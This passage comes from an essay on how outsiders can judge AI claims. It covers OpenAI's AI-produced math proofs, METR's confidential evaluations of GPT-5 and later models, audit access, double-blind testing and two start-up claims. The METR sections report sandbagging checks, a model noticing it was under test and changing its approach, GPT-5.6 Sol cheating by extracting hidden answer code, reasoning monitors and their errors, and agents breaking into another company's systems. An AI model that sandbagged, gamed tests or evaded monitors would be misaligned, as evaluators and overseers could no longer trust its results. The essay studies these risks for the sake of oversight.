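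On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced many more results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI listed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. The October paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard library, so it is hard to see how anyone could have rigged the statement.

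Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the October results. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the papers. OpenAI itself warned that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for mathematics at this level. Some papers rely on others in the release. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions depends on two other new results, so a referee has to check three papers.

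### What a correct proof leaves open

Tao returned to test conditions in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's summary, he complained that AI developers announce their successes in mathematics but not their failures, and often do not disclose what the successes cost. He also complained that it is unclear how much people guided the models and how much of each solution was already in the literature.

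Outside experts need to know how often a model fails to estimate how likely it is to solve the next problem. OpenAI's August release contained ten solutions, and the company said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If the model failed on nine problems for every one it solved, each solution cost up to $20,000 once the failures are included.

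OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. That means it had results on about 9% of them, and full solutions to about 6%. Leech and colleagues contrasted the 9% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They estimated very roughly that each October result had used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per result, including failures, was about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap, but the average does not apply to the most famous results. The Navier–Stokes agents ran for a total of 880,000 hours, about a century for a single agent, and OpenAI said the zeta function proof had not come from its standard procedure.

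A Lean certificate also cannot show how much people helped. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped prepare the August papers and formalise the proofs, but that the system had produced the mathematical arguments. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that OpenAI said most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them.

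A checked proof practically settles whether a theorem is true, but it can be only modest evidence that the model works alone. Suppose an expert thinks there was a 90% chance of seeing a particular proof if the model could work alone, and a 30% chance if it needed guidance (these numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 3, which would raise the expert's estimate that the model works alone from 50% to 75%. Hundreds of proofs from most areas of mathematics are much better evidence than one, because OpenAI would have needed many specialists to guide them all.

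A correct proof also cannot show where its ideas came from, and the Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute about this. Landymore reported that mathematicians had accused OpenAI of essentially stealing their work. In Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that the prompts Buckmaster gave its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced the model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with extensive help from AI, that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Neither proof helps outsiders decide who is right in the September dispute, because they would need records of what OpenAI's staff knew and what its model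 had trained on.

An expert should be cautious about using an unreleased model's theorems to predict how well it would do other work, such as office work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that OpenAI's released model held the record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's overall index, met the institute's standard for its own employees on tasks taken from its work. Office work is also harder to check, since a computer can check a proof step by step but has no comparable way to check a research report.

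### Comparing and explaining closed models

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a *closed model*, one that outsiders can use only by typing text and reading the reply, is enough to prove that something is possible and to produce solutions that people can verify. They consider it less suitable for measuring how well a model performs or comparing it with others, and unsuitable for explaining its internal mechanism. Outsiders cannot type anything into an unreleased model, but the first two uses are still possible because they require only the model's output.

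A model can change while its name stays the same. Between March and June 2023, the accuracy of OpenAI's models at telling whether a number was prime changed by up to 60%. The two o3 scores are another example, because they came from different systems.

Michaelov and colleagues also point out that a closed product may combine a language model with search, calculators, hidden instructions and other software, so outsiders cannot tell which part produced a result. In the case of the Navier–Stokes proof, the model may have been much better than its predecessors, or most of the improvement may have come from organising 10,000 copies of it. A competitor trying to catch up would want to know which, but the validity of the proof doesn't depend on the answer.

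The advice from Michaelov and colleagues is sometimes stricter than an outside expert needs. The CASP assessors reliably ranked AlphaFold 2 above its rivals without seeing any of its code, because all entrants predicted the structures of the same proteins by the same deadline. Michaelov and colleagues could reply that the contest compared only particular entries, and did not show why AlphaFold 2 won or how a later version would perform. But a well-run contest may be enough for choosing between developers.

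Mathematicians have begun to run such contests. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems and 24 hours, with no human input. Thirty experts graded the anonymised answers, and wrong answers could lose points. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, which runs Astra with additional software, solved nine for $1,888. Both used the same model, so the comparison gives some idea of how much the additional software and computing contributed. A system built on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, solved none for about $2,000. First Proof published the problems, answers, costs and logs, which addresses most of Tao's complaints. Its reviewers found that only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

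Adamczewski and Bloom used harder problems. They chose 68 that were still open in August 2026, most of them far from routine, and gave each of five models a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Astra's rate is lower than the 9% from October, but OpenAI used different problems and a different model, so the two figures do not show which model is better.

OpenAI could have made its October figure much more informative without giving anyone access to the model. It could have given an outside body the list of 4,000 problems beforehand, along with the exact prompts and a limit on computing. Everyone could then have counted the failures as well as the successes.

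## Confidential questioning: METR's evaluation of GPT-5

Developers sometimes need to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, and its outputs alone can't prove this. If the model fails a task, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have failed on purpose. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, faced this difficulty in the summer of 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. Besides testing the model, METR read some of its private reasoning and asked OpenAI a list of questions about how the company had trained it.

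### What METR had to judge

METR spent three weeks evaluating gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that METR tentatively concluded the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster. METR also thought it unlikely that the model could seriously mislead researchers about its own abilities, sabotage AI development, or carry out *rogue replication*, which means acquiring and keeping the resources it would need to run independently of people. METR thought these conclusions held with some margin and would probably stay true after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

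The last conclusion is a forecast, and METR soon pointed out a flaw in it. The forecast described the next model by its capability rather than by when it would arrive or how much computing would go into it. This made the forecast nearly circular, since it amounted to saying that a modestly better model would be only modestly better. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR instead forecast the next six months.

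### The time horizon

METR's main measurement was the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, so METR first had contractors do most of the tasks. An AI agent (the model plus software that lets it use a computer) then attempted them, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures. A curve of this kind has the form

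P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with an hour and a half for o3. GPT-5 was much less reliable than that may suggest, as its success rate was 80% on tasks only about 26 minutes long. GPT-5's two figures make b about 0.83, which implies that it would complete roughly a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours.

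The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. METR explained that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, since AI agents might have done better or worse on a different set. That would shift the results for all models in the same direction, so METR can compare two models more confidently than it can measure either one.

METR also needed to know that its tasks were hard enough to show the most GPT-5 could do. If GPT-5 had completed nearly all of them, the result would have set only a lower bound on its abilities. METR found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, and was confident that the model failed them because it lacked the ability, not because the tasks were broken.

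### What each question was for

A test shows the most a model can do only if the model performs as well as it can and the testers know how to elicit that performance. METR therefore asked OpenAI about both. The system card summarizes six of the assertions OpenAI made in reply. The right-hand column shows the mistake that each assertion, if true, would help METR avoid.

| OpenAI's assertion | Mistaken inference it guards against |
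|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities | The model failed, so it lacks the ability |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Its reasoning looks innocent, so its intentions are |
| The measured abilities fit the trend expected from the increase in training compute | The score is on trend, so there has been no hidden leap |
| There was no particular reason to think its reasoning harder to monitor than METR would assume | A monitor that suits earlier models will suit this one |
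| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results | METR's tasks found no danger, so OpenAI's own tests found none |
| OpenAI knew of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | METR's agent got nearly the best out of the model |

The second assertion was especially important because METR relied on reading GPT-5's chains of thought. If a developer punishes a model in training for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing that it intends to.

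METR used a program built on a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, to search 789 runs for *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly in a test) and found no clear evidence of it. However, people who read some of the runs found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was in a test and changed its approach as a result. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on, though in others it guessed the wrong test or the wrong organisation.

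How much a clean search should reassure an expert depends on OpenAI's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert gives a 5% chance that the model is sandbagging, and that the search never flags an honest model. A sandbagging model has a 10% chance of escaping detection if its reasoning is candid, and a 95% chance if OpenAI has trained it to hide its intentions. A clean search then lowers the expert's 5% to about 0.5% in the first case, but only to 4.8% in the second. An expert who is 90% sure, based on OpenAI's answer, that the reasoning is candid should end up at about 1%, roughly double the figure for an expert who is certain.

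### What rested on OpenAI's word

METR measured GPT-5's time horizon itself and could repeat the measurement once the model was on sale. Its conclusions about faster research and rogue replication also depended on its judgment of how well test results carry over to real work. METR thought that tests overstate AI agents' abilities. Some agents could finish hour-long programming tasks but still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial from early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

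The conclusion that GPT-5 could not seriously mislead its testers depended most on information from OpenAI. METR had not used rigorous countermeasures, and accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests. It thought GPT-5 could have faked the results undetected only if its abilities had taken a leap, which it judged unlikely after reviewing what OpenAI had told it. METR reported that this information made it much more confident than in earlier evaluations, but nobody outside OpenAI had checked the information. METR wrote that it had not independently verified similar answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assumed they were true.

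Such answers deserve some weight because they were specific and OpenAI gave them to experts who could compare them with what they saw in the tests. A company with something to hide would also have had to lie to the experts, whereas it could have left the subject out of a press release.

But an honest answer can also be wrong. The people answering for OpenAI could report only the evidence and techniques they knew about. Even Douglas Lenat, who wrote the program AM, spent years giving a sincere explanation of its success that he later revised. In November 2025 OpenAI told METR that a version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final, then warned a day later that a bug might have affected it. METR had to collect its results again and sent OpenAI a draft report two days after the warning.

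METR's evaluation also came late. By then, OpenAI could have already used a dangerous model internally, or thieves could have stolen its weights. METR noted that if it had found serious risks of this kind, the best time to act would already have passed.

### OpenAI's review of the text

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report on GPT-5 before METR published it. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a LessWrong comment that METR had taken out details and exact wording of the list of questions, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that these cuts did not affect the conclusions or the tone.

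The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes the arrangement in more detail. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information, not approve conclusions about safety. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Of the three things METR removed, the wording of the questions is probably the greatest loss to outside experts. "No direct training pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure. For example, a model rewarded for answers that look honest might also learn to write reasoning that looks honest. Outsiders have only a summary of the answer, so they cannot tell whether METR asked about this. Publishing the exact questions and answers would presumably do OpenAI very little harm, except where an answer contains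 technical details.

### Wider access in 2026

METR's access improved after GPT-5, though not steadily.

| Evaluation | What METR had | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks with the model, some of its reasoning, answers to more questions | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Four companies' internal AI agents, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, non-public information | Companies could redact non-public information or leave silently, but not veto the report |
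| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning, updated answers | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| The pace of AI research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Eleven weeks at the company, interviews, internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

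For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR added questions on two subjects. It asked whether the model had unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage evidence or security at OpenAI. OpenAI answered that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work and did not let it do security-critical work without some human oversight. METR also asked whether its own assumptions about the next six months were reasonable. It had estimated that time horizons would stay below 20 hours unless there was a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing. OpenAI's answer to that question is confidential.

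In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later, METR depended more on private evidence from the developer because its own measurement worked less well. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) got a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR may come to depend on developers more often, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities METR tests are getting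 harder to measure.

METR was somewhat reassured by the bad behaviour it saw and the incidents OpenAI reported to it, because they suggested that OpenAI would also catch and report something worse. But it warned that a later model that seemed to behave much better might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thought nobody could rule this out in an ordinary evaluation before release, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

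METR's work at Anthropic came closest to long questioning. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. After weeks of good access, METR was in roughly the same position as those researchers and shared their doubts.

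### Levels of assurance

Readers of these reports need to know how much the evaluators checked and how much they took on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies' safety and security claims. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system's properties. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the whole company. AAL-4, the highest level, would let them rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and said that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

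On this scale, METR's work on GPT-5 was probably AAL-1, and its work at Anthropic was closer to AAL-2. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR and other organisations that assess AI systems, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. That is no reason to reject the scale, which also makes the weaknesses of their own work easier to see.

The six assertions about GPT-5 differ in how easily an auditor with more access could check them. An auditor could read the code that calculated the model's rewards and a sample of the training records to find out whether training pushed it to hide its reasoning. Checking that OpenAI knew of no contrary evidence is harder, because such evidence might exist only in one employee's unshared notes. Private interviews with several employees would help, especially if their managers could not find out who had said what.

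### How much access an auditor needs

Auditors usually want more access to the inside of a model, which developers resist giving. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far other resources can replace this access. They trained small neural networks, called *probes*, to perform three kinds of audit. For each audit, they varied how many of the target model's internal layers the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and its size. They then compared the best results for each combination of resources. If two combinations performed equally well, an auditor could substitute one resource for another.

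| Audit task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect whether a developer passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one | Access to internal layers |
| Detect lies by four large language models | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from more queries and a larger probe |

More access did not always help the probes detect kinds of lie that were absent from their training data, but making the probes larger still did.

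METR's worry about sandbagging resembles the second and third tasks more than the first. If the results apply to sandbagging, running GPT-5 on many more tasks would have helped less than some access to its internal layers. In an earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it queries did not. But the first two audits used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, and the probes were trained on examples already labelled as honest or dishonest. An auditor of a new model has few reliable examples of it lying, so the results are a better guide to which resources to request than to how much of each would be enough.

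### How a double-blind evaluation works

METR had to trust OpenAI's answers partly because each side had information it wanted to keep private. A developer will not hand over its weights, and an evaluator does not want the developer to see the test, because the developer could train on it. This was the problem with FrontierMath, where OpenAI had most of the solutions. In a *double-blind evaluation*, the evaluator never sees the model and the developer never sees the test.

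It can work as follows:

1. The two sides write a short program that gives the test to the model, scores the answers and releases only the results they have agreed on. Both read the program.
2. They load it into a *secure enclave*, a part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.
3. The chip signs a statement identifying exactly which program is running. Each side checks that it is the agreed one.
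4. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the test, both encrypted. Only the program in the enclave receives the keys.
5. The program runs the test with no connection to the outside, and releases the score with a digital fingerprint of the model and another of the test.
6. The enclave erases everything else. If the developer later releases the weights, or shows them to an auditor, anyone who has them can use the fingerprint to check that they are the ones the program tested.

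The score reveals very little about the test. If it is the number of correct answers out of 100, it carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits of information. A developer that could submit hundreds of slightly different models might learn what raises the score, so the two sides should agree beforehand on a limit to the number of attempts.

This method removes the need to trust the developer about the score, but both sides still have to trust the chip's maker. Large models also need many chips, which complicates the set-up.

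A bigger problem is that nobody sees how the model got its answers. A double-blind test of GPT-5.6 Sol could have produced a time horizon of 11 hours or one of over 270, depending on how well the agreed program detected cheating. A monitor could run inside the enclave, but monitors make mistakes. When METR used one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, human reviewers confirmed cheating in only 14 of the 27 runs it flagged. The two sides would therefore probably have to let a few reviewers read the suspicious runs.

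A double-blind test would also leave most of METR's questions unanswered, because a score does not show how a developer trained a model. But the same technique could answer some of them. For example, the agreed program could search the developer's training data for the evaluator's test questions and report only how many it found.

### Dependence on goodwill

The more serious objection to confidential review is that an evaluator who criticises a developer may not get in again. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its need for good relations with companies had affected its work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship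 more than the company needs the evaluation. Any company could also have withdrawn without disclosure, so readers cannot tell whether another one did.

METR's defenders can point out that it has publicly disagreed with a developer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but judged that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. When METR (2026) updated its review of Anthropic's February report, it published both versions with an appendix on the differences. Anthropic could veto a review of its August report, as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed, but it asked for only minor changes. Unlike Appen, which tests models for a fee,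 METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though it does accept free access to models.

These are good reasons to trust METR, but they do not solve the problem for other evaluators or for less cooperative companies. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the two sides had agreed seven questions in advance, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigators could not query the main model involved. Agreeing questions in advance gives investigators little room to follow up surprising answers. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on goodwill, as would a rule that a company cannot withdraw unnoticed.

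### Findings that others cannot repeat

Outsiders also object that they cannot check an evaluator's reasoning when the evidence is secret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks third parties can usefully verify companies' claims, but that there is not yet much to verify them against. Nobody has settled on methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could find true or false. She thinks researchers cannot develop safety standards if they must rely on "opaque judgment".

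Brundage and colleagues had argued eight months earlier that transparency alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They compare AI auditors to financial auditors, who read private accounts and publish conclusions that investors rely on. The comparison is weakest on the point Cotra raises, because accountants who check the same books follow established rules, while AI evaluators may reasonably disagree about what the same evidence means.

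A second evaluator could at least reveal the disagreement. One proposal is for scientific conferences to set up confidential expert panels, which could question a developer's staff under a nondisclosure agreement and publish a short verdict without revealing the design. Panel members should write down their own probabilities before they discuss the evidence, then publish the range and a list of what the developer refused to show them. If five experts saw the same material and put the system's chance of success at anywhere from 5% to 60%, outsiders would learn that the secret evidence is ambiguous, which a single confident report could have hidden.

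A panel that meets for a day or two could not repeat METR's measurements, so it would be better suited to judging a design than its performance. It would also face Arrow's paradox, since the experts best able to judge a new training method could also reuse it. A conference would therefore probably have to choose some members who work in neighbouring fields or have recently retired from research, and give them more time to learn about the design.

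## Two start-up claims: Prothean Systems and Subquadratic

Outside experts usually have to judge a start-up from what it publishes online, without an auditor's access or a confidential panel. When Prothean Systems announced that it had surpassed AGI, that material was enough to refute the claim within about a week. In May 2026, Subquadratic announced a way for language models to read long texts with far less computation, a claim that was much harder to judge. The company kept its method secret but published many numbers, and in December it opened a model to the public.

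### Prothean's 400 tasks

Prothean said its system had solved all 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of ARC Prize's reasoning test, in 0.887 seconds. It was apparently looking for investors and invited researchers to verify the work, but it did not publish the code repository they would have needed. The software blogger aphyr reviewed Prothean's white paper, website and public code.

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, so Prothean could not have solved "all 400". Its instructions told researchers to download the tasks from a nonexistent address in the repository for the test's first version. That version had 400 evaluation tasks, so Prothean may have confused the two. Even so, its claim about ARC-AGI-2 was false, and a team that had run the test would have known how many tasks it contained.

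The online demonstration was much simpler than Prothean's descriptions.

| What Prothean described | What aphyr found |
|---|---|
| An assistant that uses "no servers" | One question sent two queries to Wikipedia and ten messages to an online database |
| Compression that adapts to the data, in nine stages | A single call to a free compression library |
| A firewall that checks every operation and enforces alignment | Three searches for text that looks like email addresses, card numbers or passwords |
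| "Semantic bridging" between two concepts | Words from a fixed list, with the number of words depending on how many letters the user typed |

Without running any code, a reader can see that two formulas in the white paper are wrong. One gives the depth of a tree of n linked items as φⁿ/√5, where φ is the golden ratio (about 1.618). For six items this gives a depth of about eight, but the deepest possible tree, a single chain, has only five links. The other formula, a "transcendence score", multiplies a weighted average of four marks between 0 and 1 by φ and keeps only the part after the decimal point, so a higher average can produce a lower score. A system with an average of 0.61 scores 0.99, one with 0.62 scores 0.003, and a perfect one scores 0.62.

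The reductions claimed for the nine compression stages add up to 113%, but this isn't necessarily an error. If each reduction applies to what the previous stage left, the file shrinks to 27% of its original size. The figures are impossible only if each is a share of the original file. A critic should rely on errors that remain under the most charitable reading, such as the one in the number of tasks.

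### Why refuting is easier than confirming

A single false consequence refutes a claim, but a true consequence may barely support it, because false claims also have many true consequences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team that had run ARC-AGI-2 would state the number of tasks correctly 99.9% of the time, and a team that had not would do so 90% of the time. Stating the right number then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which barely changes the odds that the team ran the benchmark, while stating the wrong number has a ratio of 0.001/0.1, or 0.01, which divides those odds by 100.

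These errors refute Prothean's claims, but they do not prove that it had nothing. The demonstration could have been a mock-up of a better program in the missing repository, although nothing public suggested that one existed. The prose and the code's history led aphyr to suspect that language models had produced most of the material, and aphyr warned that people who use them heavily can convince themselves they have made a breakthrough. The founders may therefore have been sincere. A long white paper full of formulas is also weaker evidence of real work now that language models can write one.

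### What attention costs

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *dense attention*, the standard method since 2017, each layer of the model compares every token with all the earlier ones to find out which are relevant. For n tokens that takes about n²/2 comparisons, so doubling the text quadruples the work. *Sparse attention* saves work by using only some of the earlier tokens. The table shows the effect of keeping 8,192 of them for each token. (Here 1 million means 1,048,576, as it usually does for these models.)

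| Length of text | Dense comparisons per layer | Comparisons if each token keeps 8,192 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 8.6 billion | 1.1 billion | 8 times |
| 1 million | 550 billion | 8.6 billion | 64 times |
| 2 million | 2.2 trillion | 17 billion | 128 times |
| 12 million | 79 trillion | 103 billion | 768 times |

The hard part is choosing which tokens to keep. A fixed rule, such as keeping the nearest ones, takes little compute but misses anything important further back. Raschka's *DeepSeek Sparse Attention From Scratch* explains that DeepSeek replaced the fixed rule with a small learned *indexer* that picks which earlier tokens to attend to. But the indexer still gives every pair of tokens a quick score, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length. Subquadratic's researchers Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues calculated in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*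 that in one DeepSeek model the indexer uses more compute than the attention step itself once a text passes about 52,000 tokens, and 16 times as much at 1 million. Subquadratic's important claim was that it could also choose the tokens with compute that grows only linearly with the text's length.

### The launch and the first verdicts

Subquadratic, a Miami company with $29 million in seed funding, announced its model SubQ on 5 May 2026. It said that the computing needed for attention grew linearly with input length and that a research version could read 12 million tokens at once. According to *Miami startup Subquadratic claims 1,000x AI efficiency gain with SubQ model*, the company also claimed that at this length SubQ needed almost 1,000 times less attention computing than other frontier models. Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026) said that SubQ selects tokens by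 their content but did not explain how. The company released no weights or full technical report, and promised a model card later.

The post had careless errors, such as giving the speed-up at 1 million tokens as 56.2 times in one table and 52.2 times in another. Unlike Prothean's error, this discrepancy does not undermine the claim of a large speed-up, because both figures are large.

In the best-known reaction, quoted in *A startup claims it broke through a bottleneck that's holding back LLMs* (2026), the AI engineer Dan McAteer called SubQ "either the biggest breakthrough since the Transformer" or "AI Theranos". Theranos was a blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for fraud. The AI researcher John Rysana was calmer and called SubQ "just subquadratic attention done well". Others suspected that Subquadratic had adapted somebody else's open model.

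Cuth (2026), in *Real company. Unverified claims*, assessed the launch claims separately. Cuth accepted that the company was real and thought a 52-fold speed-up plausible, since sparse attention is supposed to be faster. Cuth was suspicious of the score of 83.0 on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find several similar items in a long text, because a third party had confirmed only 65.9 for the version meant for customers. Cuth advised readers to reserve judgement.

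Cuth also compared the launch to Magic.dev's. In August 2024 that start-up announced a 100-million-token model with about the same thousandfold saving in computation. The company raised more than $500 million, but by May 2026 no outsider had validated the model. One similar company is a very small reference class. Cuth's list of earlier attempts to reduce the computation attention needs was more useful, because it concerned the method rather than the company. In some of those designs, computation grew only linearly with input length, but they performed worse than dense attention in the largest models. Others still had a quadratic component. An expert could get a low but respectable base rate from that list without knowing anything about Subquadratic's founders.

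### What Appen measured

Subquadratic brought in Appen, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers. *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) reported the May tests, and *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) reported another set in June. Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani write that Subquadratic "engaged" Appen, so Subquadratic presumably paid for the work and had a say in which tests to run.

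| Test | Result | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Time for attention at 1 million tokens, May | 0.38 seconds, against 21.4 for a dense method | How much faster the whole model is |
| Operations for attention at 1 million tokens, May | 62.8 times fewer than dense attention | Savings on longer texts |
| Finding eight items in up to 1 million tokens, May | 86.2% | Whether it can do this in longer texts |
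| Finding one item in 1 and 2 million tokens, June | 50 out of 50 at each length | Harder tasks at these lengths |
| Finding one item in 6 and 12 million tokens, June | 98% at each length | Whether the main model can do it, since Appen tested a "nano variant" |

The May report contains the best evidence for linear growth. When the text became eight times as long, Subquadratic's attention took 7.95 times as long, whereas dense attention would take about 64 times as long. The 56-fold speed-up is less reliable because the dense program, FlashAttention-2, ran at about 425 trillion operations a second, under a fifth of the peak rate of NVIDIA's B200 chip. A dense program written for that chip would probably narrow the gap in speed, but it would not change the count of operations.

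In an earlier version of its *Technical Benchmark Brief*, Appen said that it had used only Subquadratic's API, the online interface through which customers send text to a model. In the later version, Appen says that for the timings and operation counts, it also had the key code and reviewed it. The later account is easier to believe, because nobody can count a model's operations through an API. It also means that someone outside Subquadratic has seen the secret method. But the brief does not explain the method, so readers have to trust Appen's review, much as METR's readers had to trust OpenAI's answers.

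The evidence at 12 million tokens is thin. Appen's tests beyond 2 million tokens were of the nano variant, though Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026) wrongly reported that there were no such tests. Ramirez and colleagues credit the same 98% scores to SubQ-1.1-Small, but the caption of their chart gives 100%. With only 50 attempts, a score of 98% is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. The task, finding one unique code in unrelated text, was also the easiest of its kind. In May, on texts of only 128,000 tokens, SubQ had scored 100% on tasks like this but 68% on the hardest version with several keys.

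Subquadratic also arranged for less selective testing. LayerLens (2026), which publicly compares more than 200 models, announced in May that it would run its usual tests on SubQ and publish the results alongside those of the other models.

### The borrowed model

The June technical report confirmed the suspicion that Subquadratic had started with an existing model whose weights were available to download. The company replaced the model's dense attention. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) adds that the company then trained the model on roughly a trillion more tokens.

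Neither document names the original model. Its context window was about 262,000 tokens, which matches several of Alibaba's Qwen models but also some of Moonshot AI's Kimi models. It is therefore reasonable to guess that Subquadratic reused Qwen weights, but nobody has established this.

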